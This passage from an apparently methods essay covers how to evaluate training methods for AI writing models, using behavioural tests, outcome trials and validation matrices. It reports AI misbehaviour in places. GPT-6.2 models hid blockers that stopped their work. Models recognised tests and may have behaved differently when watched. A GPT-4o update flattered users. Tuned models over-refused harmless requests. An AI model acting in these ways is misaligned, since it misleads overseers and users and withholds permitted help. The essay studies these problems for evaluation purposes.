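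Averages can also hide losses. In one study of majority voting that Gupta and Joshi cite, the trained models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. A writing model could likewise become more dependable on ordinary prompts but lose the ability to handle strange ones. A report should therefore list gains and losses item by item.

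### Does a gain in mathematics predict a gain in writing?

Even if a method passes a withheld-answer trial with all these controls, we are still assuming that it also works on open-ended tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues provide a way to test this assumption in *Where and What to Reward?* (first released in May 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base repeatedly, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only where the prompts and the reward came from. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was never given an answer key.

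The table shows some of the results in percent. MATH-500 and HumanEval, a programming test, have checkable answers. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates from an AI judge.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
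| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The trained models score within 2.2 points of each other on MATH-500, but their AlpacaEval scores differ by up to 31.3 points. The mathematics scores alone could not have shown which model would do best on open-ended requests. They did predict some improvement, since even training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points. But the starting model had never learned to hold a conversation, so it had easy gains to make. A method like SpyRL starts from a model that already follows instructions, so similar gains can't be assumed.

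The small differences in mathematics fit the placebo results. If many kinds of training bring out much the same existing ability, a mathematics test is weak evidence about the reward. Yin and colleagues did not include a random reward among their main configurations, so the size of that effect here is unknown. They did check whether formatting explained the improvement on MATH-500, and found that most of it came from fewer reasoning errors.

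Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on open-ended tasks "require a reward model". Their evidence comes from AI judges, whose errors may favour the models trained on a reward model. As a precaution, they adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting, and the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8. They also replaced the judge, Qwen2-72B, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order stayed the same, but the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and its lead over the mathematics-trained model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The direction of the result therefore looks fairly solid among AI judges, but its size depends heavily on which judge is used.

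"Require" is also too strong. Yin and colleagues compared reward models only with answer checks, which don't measure the tone, structure or usefulness of a response. Other rewards can reflect these qualities without a reward model, as the BLEU reward in the study by Chang and colleagues apparently did. The comparison by Yin and colleagues does show that success on mathematics can't replace a test on the open-ended task.

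## Behavioural tests kept out of training

Behavioural tests use fixed rules to score the many parts of open-ended work that have right answers. For example, a program can check whether a summary gives the right date for a factory's closure, even though no program can check whether the summary as a whole is good. Unlike a trial on mathematics, these tests examine the summaries or stories themselves.

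### Ten planted facts in each of 100 reports

Suppose a team wants to know whether a judge-free method has improved a model's summaries of company reports. It takes 100 recent reports and adds ten invented facts to each, all important enough that a reader would want them in a summary, such as "The Harlow depot closed on 14 March after a flood destroyed 212 pallets of stock." The model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, so it has to get them from the report.

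Before either model writes anything, the team sets a rule for each fact. For example, a summary keeps the Harlow fact if "Harlow" and "212" appear in the same sentence. Recall is the number of facts kept, out of 1,000.

Unsupported claims are statements in a summary that the report doesn't back up. A program can find some of them by flagging every number and proper name in the summary that isn't in the report, allowing for rounding. It would miss a false claim that uses only the report's own words, such as "the Harlow depot opened on 14 March". People therefore need to check a random sample of summaries against the reports, including some in which the program counted a fact as kept.

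The table gives invented results for the original model and for two training methods.

| Model | Words per summary | Facts kept, of 1,000 | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 600 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Original, asked for 310 words | 310 | 740 | 124 | 4.0 |
| Trained with method A | 310 | 720 | 150 | 4.8 |
| Trained with method B | 200 | 700 | 60 | 3.0 |

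Method B improved the model's summaries, which keep 100 more facts than the original model's in the same number of words and make fewer unsupported claims. Method A has higher recall than method B, but it mostly taught the model to write more. When simply asked for 310 words, the original model keeps more facts than method A does and makes fewer unsupported claims.

It is safer to compare models on summaries of the same length than to divide facts by words. The original model keeps 3.0 facts per 100 words in its short summaries and 2.4 in its long ones, presumably because it puts the most important facts in first. Any method that lengthened summaries would therefore score lower on this ratio, even if the extra length was useful.

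Method B's gain averages one fact per report. A summary that skips a section loses every fact in it, so the 1,000 facts are not independent, and the margin of error has to be calculated from the differences on the 100 reports. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 3 facts across reports, the standard error is 3 / √100, or 0.3. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 facts per report, or 4 to 16 percentage points of recall.

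The team can also plant a few trivial facts, such as the colour of the depot's doors. The model will leave these out if it has learned to select, but keep them if it has learned to copy more of the report.

### Scoring rules for other behaviours

A prompt for almost any kind of writing can include instructions that a program can check. For example, it might ask for a story of 400 to 500 words, in four paragraphs, without the word "suddenly". The team should report both the share of instructions followed and the share of outputs that follow every instruction. If a model follows each of four instructions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all four in only about 66% of its outputs.

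Contradictions in a long story are harder to score by rule, but the prompt can require the story to state some facts explicitly. For example, it can give the main character's date of birth and ask for every chapter to begin with the date and the character's age. A program can then check the arithmetic. This catches only errors of time and age. Other contradictions, such as a character who loses an arm in chapter two but has both arms in chapter nine, need human readers or a model that compares pairs of sentences.

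To test whether a model gives in to a user's false statement, the team asks each factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has asserted a wrong answer. The team counts only the questions that the model answers correctly the first time. If it gets 160 right and switches to the user's wrong answer on 24 of them, it gives in 15% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score of zero, so the test also needs cases in which the user correctly points out a mistake.

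A test of needless refusals uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. It should also include requests that the model ought to decline, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Even a simple count of refusals would have exposed the policy that misled its AI judges.

Counting refusals by searching for typical refusal words can fail. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 open-ended responses and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Models that used more refusal words got lower human ratings for caution, with a correlation of −0.42, so Contreras discarded that measure. The number of words per response did better, correlating at 0.44 with human ratings of verbosity. A fixed rule therefore needs checking against human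 labels before use. For refusals, it may be better to check whether the response contains the requested help, such as the name of a command that ends the process.

Asking a model how it behaves can't replace testing it. Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about behaviours such as refusing too often and adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

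### Where preference and behaviour part

An early study of AI judges suggests why specific tests are necessary. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they tested, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, and the conciseness score at 0.114. This doesn't prove that style mainly determined the overall verdict, because the judges may have made one general assessment and repeated it under several headings.

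The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. They altered every answer from the best-scoring model and had a judge score the answers again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are dated, and current judges may penalise errors much more heavily. A team can still use this method by planting one wrong fact in each of its own outputs and measuring how much its judge's score falls.

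*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026) gives more recent evidence about variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. In some runs, a larger teacher model wrote summaries of news articles, and they trained the model to prefer these to the human reference summaries. GPT-5-nano then compared the trained model's summaries with the human ones.

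To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and converted them into embeddings, the lists of numbers that semantic voting also uses. The score is

1 − the average cosine between pairs of outputs for the same prompt

so an average cosine of 0.93 gives a variety score of 0.07.

| Training | Win rate on news, in percent | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 36.1 | 0.46 |
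| Teacher's news summaries, three methods that learn from fixed examples | 78.5 to 83.0 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Teacher's news summaries, reinforcement learning with GRPO | 80.2 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have similar win rates, but reinforcement learning kept about three times as much variety, a difference that can't be seen from the win rate. Reading summaries of different articles together showed another defect. Models trained on the teacher's summaries often began with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues and recommends, whether the subject was food or football. About 10% of their summaries followed this pattern exactly, compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. Karouzos and colleagues call the collapse "invisible to the LLM judge" because each summary was fluent on its own.

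Low variety is not always a fault, because sixteen accurate summaries of one article should resemble each other. The summaries from models trained on the teacher's output also contradicted each other less. The teacher's own summaries used the frame about as often as theirs did, so the experiment mainly shows that models pick up a habit from the teacher they imitate. However, semantic voting also reduced variety, and it uses no teacher.

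An average score can also hide a change in one of the behaviours it includes. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested how models support people in distress (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, May 2026). A model played the user in three-turn conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses from 1 to 10 on nine behaviours. One was advice restraint, or holding back advice when someone wants to be heard.

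From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, but the average across the nine behaviours fell by only 0.32. Each behaviour makes up a ninth of the average, so the fall in advice restraint lowered it by 0.27. That 2.44-point fall was the only one of more than one point among 26 transitions from one model to its successor. Advice restraint later recovered 1.71 points in GPT-5.4.

These scores come from AI judges, so they are weaker evidence than scores from a fixed rule. Instructing GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked raised its restraint score by 3.46 points with Claude as the judge, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 with two judges from other companies. The direction of the effect looks sound, but its size depends on the judge. A simpler measure also supports the direction, since GPT-5 offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. On real conversations,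 the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings.

Current models show the same pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who relies on a model's report of its own work could easily care more about the second result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rightly gives "Blocker Deception" its own page, because a single alignment score combining the two behaviours could have shown no change.

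OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, just as an instruction helped with GPT-5's advice. Reports of behavioural tests should therefore state the exact instructions each model received, because a few added sentences can change a score as much as training does.

### Predictions and rules set in advance

The team should register its plan before seeing any results, as in a human study. The plan should include predictions, based on how the reward works, of which scores will rise, stay flat or fall.

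For example, SpyRL's detectors learn to notice missing content, so the model should keep more planted facts in summaries of a fixed length. The game doesn't involve users who state falsehoods or requests that only sound dangerous, so scores on those two tests should not change. Summaries will probably become less varied, because a civilian whose summary differs from the others attracts votes.

SpyRL training could make unsupported claims more or less common. A spy avoids votes by guessing what the blanked-out passage said, so the game may reward convincing invention. Anyone who says that SpyRL improves summaries should predict that unsupported claims will not increase. If recall and unsupported claims both rise, the model may have learned to invent more as well as include more.

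Predicting that some scores will stay flat helps to test the explanation. If needless refusals fall as sharply as recall rises, training has probably changed something broader than attention to content, and the team should find out what. The team also needs to define "flat", for example as a change of less than 3 points. A test with ten items will rarely detect a change, so finding none means little. The team should also run all these tests on the placebo model.

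The team also has to fix the scoring settings in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement showed the model's reported hallucination rate changing from 4.2% to 2% on launch day in September 2026. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance, which may well be true, but a reader can't tell whether it would have searched as hard for fixes that made the new model look worse. The revision shrank Astra's lead from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4, but it also raised Sol's rate from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. A plan that names the prompts, the scoring program and the comparison to report would settle such choices beforehand.

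A behavioural test also stops being independent when a team uses it to choose among saved versions of a model. The winning version's score will be inflated, as it is for the best of many variants on Arena. The team should choose a version by another measure, then run the behavioural tests on that version alone.

Reusing a test causes the same problem more slowly. A team that sees a poor score, adjusts its reward and tests again is training on the test by hand. A program can easily refresh planted facts by putting new names and figures into new reports. The team can publish the program but keep the current items private, so they don't end up in another model's training data.

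Fixed rules are preferable to model graders, whose scores can become biased towards the policy's style of prose. Where a model has to do the scoring, as it does for most contradictions, it should be given a narrow question, and people should check a sample of its answers. Agreement among several model judges is not enough, because it would not reveal an error they share. In the study by Contreras, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, this is only suggestive evidence of such an error.

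### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Citing OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so interprets unchanged scores as a sign of decline.

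This matters most for behaviours that a model can easily switch on and off, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a user. Recall is less affected, because a model that recognises a test still has to find the facts. But a model may include an invented sentence because it stands out from the rest of the report, so changing a figure already in the report is safer than adding a sentence. The team can check its alterations by asking the model to pick out the altered reports, which it should do no better than chance. If training has made the model better at this, a rise in recall may partly reflect that skill.

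### A checklist can miss the whole

An output can pass a set of behavioural tests and still be poor. A summary can keep every required fact but put them in an order that makes no sense, and a story can follow every instruction without contradicting itself and still be dull. The tests also depend on human judgement, because choosing which facts a summary must keep means deciding what the summary is for. With a fixed rule, people make that judgement before the outputs exist and apply it equally to both models.

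The objection is right, so no set of such tests can prove that a model writes better. They are more useful for refuting a claim. Suppose that a method that improves summaries passes a recall test 90% of the time, and one that only makes them look better passes 60% of the time. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it from 50% to 20%.

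A failed test counts only against the claims it is relevant to. If training makes a model's stories less varied, a magazine that needs fifty stories will be worse off, but a reader who wants only one may still get a better story. A method that produces summaries of the same length with fewer facts is harder to defend, because few readers want a summary that leaves out more of what matters.

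## Whether people do better with the output

A summary that keeps more of a report's facts is useful only if its readers end up knowing more. Researchers can test this by giving the output to people, or to another system, and measuring how well they do with it, so nobody has to judge whether the writing is good.

### Choosing what to measure

To test summaries, researchers give readers a summary without the report and ask them questions about the report. Whoever writes the questions should work from the full report and see neither model's summary. It helps to have one group answer with no summary, to show how much people can guess, and another with the whole report, to show the best score a summary could achieve. If those groups score 40% and 80%, a rise from 60% to 65% among summary readers closes a quarter of the remaining gap to the full-report score.

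With advice, the outcome is the decision that people take, which researchers compare with the one that experts agreed on beforehand.

Forecasts can be scored without an expert, by comparing them with what happens. Readers get a briefing from one of the models and give a probability that, say, a factory will reopen by June. The usual measure is the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the factory reopens and 0.64 if it stays shut, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The drawback is that forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known.

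For code, a natural outcome to measure is whether the people who maintain a project accept the change. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

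That estimate already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not respond to feedback as a human programmer would. A maintainer's decision is still an opinion, but it comes from someone who would have to maintain the code.

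Advertising text has the most plentiful outcomes, clicks and sales.

### A trial of an old and a new summariser

Suppose that readers answer 60% of questions correctly with the original model's summaries, and a team thinks its judge-free method raises this to 65%. Both models summarise the same 200 recent reports at the same length. Software assigns each participant to one model at random, and the participant reads one summary and answers one question. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

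n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 is 0.60 and p2 is 0.65. This gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 people per group and 2,940 in all. If the new group does score 5 points higher, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

A trial with 100 people per group would detect the gain only about 11% of the time, and the worse model would come out ahead nearly a quarter of the time.

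Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed. If each participant reads ten short summaries and answers a question on each, and one person's answers correlate at 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many answers as it would with one question per person, by the design effect used for human studies, but only about 560 people. Giving everyone five summaries from each model, in random order, cancels out differences in reading ability and reduces the number to about 265. The trial also needs many reports, because a method may help with some and do harm with others.

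The unit of randomisation should match the way people use the output. *Interactor* (2026), which tested a system for writing search advertisements, randomised by single page view, which suits text that people glance at once. If colleagues share summaries, a team should randomise by office, because otherwise the new model's summaries will reach people assigned to the old model. There are far fewer offices than people, so this makes the results much less precise.

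The registered plan should name the share of correct answers as the main outcome and say how to treat people who drop out. If the new model's summaries are dull and the least patient readers give up, the remaining readers will make it look better than it is. The safest rule is to analyse everyone in the group they started in. If half of the participants stay but skip the summary, the gain shrinks to about 2.5 points and the trial needs roughly four times as many people.

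Blinding participants and markers is easy when both groups receive a summary of the same length and format. Participants will notice, though, if one group gets AI output and the other gets nothing.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of programmers. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

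The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The measured times were also self-reported, since the developers recorded how long each task took. They could report the time they had spent on a task fairly well, but they couldn't tell how long it would have taken without AI. The randomised comparison provided that estimate. Users who are asked whether a new model saves them time have to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

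The choice of outcome mattered as much as the randomisation. When Becker and colleagues allowed AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was predicted to take. If the researchers had measured productivity in lines of code, they would have reported a large gain from the same tasks.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR's February 2026 update describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

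METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) A trial that compares an old model with a new one should have much less of this problem, because nobody has to give up AI.

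With no usable trial, researchers have turned to weaker evidence. In METR's survey of May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated a median threefold increase in their speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, an assumption that failed in the first trial. Developers today are very probably faster with AI, but no trial has shown by how much.

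### Medical knowledge that did not reach the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran an Oxford-led, preregistered trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. For each one, they chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

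Software assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants with a model didn't know which one they had. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did and named relevant conditions clearly more often.

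| Model | Names a relevant condition when tested alone | Names one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions per participant's answer, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| None (control) | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final choices were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

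The models rank differently from column to column. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, so the reversals are only suggestive. But a team that uses only the first column to compare a model before and after training assumes that such reversals don't happen.

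Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how people did. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results across the ten scenarios were unrelated to how often people named one. Replacing human readers with a model is therefore risky unless the summaries are meant for a program.

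The trial used models from 2024 and invented cases instead of real illness, so it is poor evidence about how much patients benefit from current models. With 600 responses per group, it could also reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more in the chosen action, so it could have missed a modest benefit from any one model.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Unlike these two studies, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a model. Meta ran the comparison on Facebook, where advertisers can have a language model write variations of their text. The researchers took past advertisements that were identical except for the text and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. They used this reward model to train AdLlama, then compared AdLlama with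 the model it started from, which had learned only to imitate selected advertisements.

The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 US advertisers randomly assigned to one of the two models. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain even with this many advertisers.

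Because the trial compared advertisers, it measured the effect of having the tool, including how people chose to use it. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from giving it more variations to choose from rather than from better writing. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether the training improved the writing, though it hardly matters to Meta.

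The researchers acknowledge that clicks stand in for what advertisers want, usually sales. They used clicks because sales are much rarer. If one click in twenty leads to a sale, detecting the same percentage rise in sales takes about twenty times as many views.

This is strong evidence that the training did what its reward specified, since the clicks came from new people seeing new text. But the reward and the trial both measured clicks, so a misleading headline that drew clicks would have counted as a success in both, and the trial couldn't reveal any way in which clicks are a bad guide.

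An outcome trial needs a second measure, chosen to detect harm that the first would miss. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in which training methods aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

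### Trials of training methods in 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an outcome trial of a judge-free writing method. The closest substitutes are companies' live tests, most of which change several things at once.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write advertisements for Baidu, rewarding it for predicted sales and similar results, for variety and for following the rules. The share of views that led to a sale or similar result was 9.19% higher than under Baidu's existing system. This measure is closer to what advertisers want than clicks are, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

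Two other tests isolate the training better, though neither involves prose. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a 160-day test of a model that ranks sales leads. One version learned every month from the previous month's sales, while the control stayed fixed. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily reinforcement learning raised the click rate on suggested searches in a ten-day test on the shopping site Taobao. In both tests, the updated model also had newer data than the model it was compared with. To show the effect of the training method itself, a test would need a control that learns from the same new data in some other way.

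Live tests can also expose a failure. *DIAL* (2025) reports a live test of chatbots that developers had trained to reduce problems for users, using preferences built from simulated conversations. The problems became more frequent with real users.

The best model for a future trial may come from education. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Python to students at ten Taipei high schools for five months. Every student had the same chatbot, but they were randomly assigned practice problems chosen either by an algorithm or from a fixed list. The 770 students in the analysis then took a written exam without AI, and outside graders marked it. The algorithm group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The trial tested the order of the problems, but a team could use the same design to test a training method by varying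 the chatbot instead.

### Approval as a hidden judge

Clicks and return visits are behaviour, but they often reflect users' opinions of the responses. A user who presses thumbs-up is grading the response, and one who comes back the next day may have found the answers useful or merely pleasant. A company that trains on these signals is using its users as the judge, and they judge the advice before they know whether it was any good.

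OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI hadn't separated the effects of the changes, so it didn't know how much the ratings contributed.

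Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and it did well on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Users' approval was part of the reward and most of this test, so in the earlier notation, R and E shared an error. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

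The testers were also giving opinions, but they were less likely to share the users' error, since nobody was flattering them about their own lives and plans. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Asking about the longer term may help a little. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked a trained model's advice above the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons when asked which would help more in the long run, but in only 49.5% when asked which they preferred right away. The long-run rankings are still predictions, and nobody followed up to check whether they were right.

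Higher engagement sometimes reflects a real benefit. In the Taipei trial, the statistical analysis suggested that the algorithm worked by keeping students more engaged. The exam was still needed to show that they had benefited, because a chatbot that simply gave them the answers might have engaged them too.

### What these trials cost

The cost of outcome trials varies widely. METR paid developers roughly $74,000 in its first developer trial, for about 490 hours of work at $150 an hour. Participants in the medical trial received £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in total. At that rate, paying the 2,940 readers in the summary trial would cost about £6,600, which most teams that can train a model can afford. The larger expenses are making a trial realistic and paying the people who prepare the material.

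Delay is harder to avoid. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when all three models were old. This matters less to a team testing a training method than to one testing a product, because a finding about the method may still hold for newer models. But the team can't run such a trial on every saved version of its model.

The results are also narrow. A method that improves summaries of company reports may not improve medical advice, or even summaries for readers who already know the company. A team should run the trial on the use it most wants to make claims about.

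This kind of test may not exist for literature. A novel's sales depend on its cover and publicity, and people finish thrillers they later call bad. Researchers could check whether readers remember a story a month later, but people remember irritating stories too. Each of these measures tracks one effect a story can have on a reader, and someone still has to decide whether a good story would have that effect.

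## How separate tests add up, with one published claim examined

Every test of writing has gaps, and fiction may have no outcome to measure. A convincing case therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, and each kind adds more the less its mistakes overlap with those of the others.

Suppose a real improvement passes a test 90% of the time and a false one passes 30% of the time. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the improvement is real to 75%. Passing a second test with the same rates raises it to 90%, as long as the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. But if 80% of the false improvements that pass one test also pass the other, the second pass raises the probability only from 75% to 77%.

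### Which scores should agree

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a standard way to check whether several tests of a trait measure the same thing. It checks for convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring one quality agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different qualities don't agree too closely. Any score reflects both the quality and the method of measuring it, so separating the two takes at least two qualities and two methods.

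For example, a team could have an AI judge and blind human readers rate 200 summaries for coverage (how much of the important content they include) and accuracy (how free they are of false claims). The team could also use fixed rules, scoring coverage by the number of planted facts each summary keeps and accuracy by the share of its names and numbers that appear in the report. The table gives invented correlations, with bold type where two methods measure the same quality.

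| | AI judge, coverage | AI judge, accuracy | Readers, coverage | Readers, accuracy | Rule, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, accuracy | 0.58 | | | | |
| Readers, coverage | **0.62** | 0.18 | | | |
| Readers, accuracy | 0.18 | **0.37** | 0.22 | | |
| Rule, coverage | **0.48** | 0.02 | **0.64** | 0.06 | |
| Rule, accuracy | 0.05 | **0.24** | 0.06 | **0.56** | 0.06 |

The bold correlations should be high and the others low. Campbell and Fiske require each bold number to be clearly above zero. It should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities, both when the methods differ and when the method is the same. (They also look for the same pattern among the qualities under every method, which takes at least three qualities.)

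The readers' and the rules' ratings meet these requirements when compared with each other, but the AI judge's ratings mostly don't. Its accuracy ratings correlate at 0.58 with its own coverage ratings, but at only 0.37 with the readers' accuracy ratings and 0.24 with the rule's. Both of its ratings seem to reflect a single overall judgment of the summary. A team with only the AI judge's ratings would see coverage and accuracy rise together and might count that as two findings.

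Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed in this way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

To test a training method, the team should correlate gains instead of raw scores. A gain is the trained model's score minus the original model's, calculated for each report on each measure. With raw scores, a few difficult reports could lower the scores on every measure and make the measures correlate, even if the gains did not. Comparisons across models have a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that the common factor behind benchmark scores can mostly reflect model size rather than the ability the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

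*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's method to language models, using three methods to measure six personality traits in models playing assigned characters. On the main dataset, measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and 99% of the tests found a correlation clearly above zero, but only 68% met all three requirements. Someone who checked only for agreement would have accepted nearly every measure, including the roughly one-third that did not separate one trait from another. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to separate, which suggests that stories may be hard to score for creativity.

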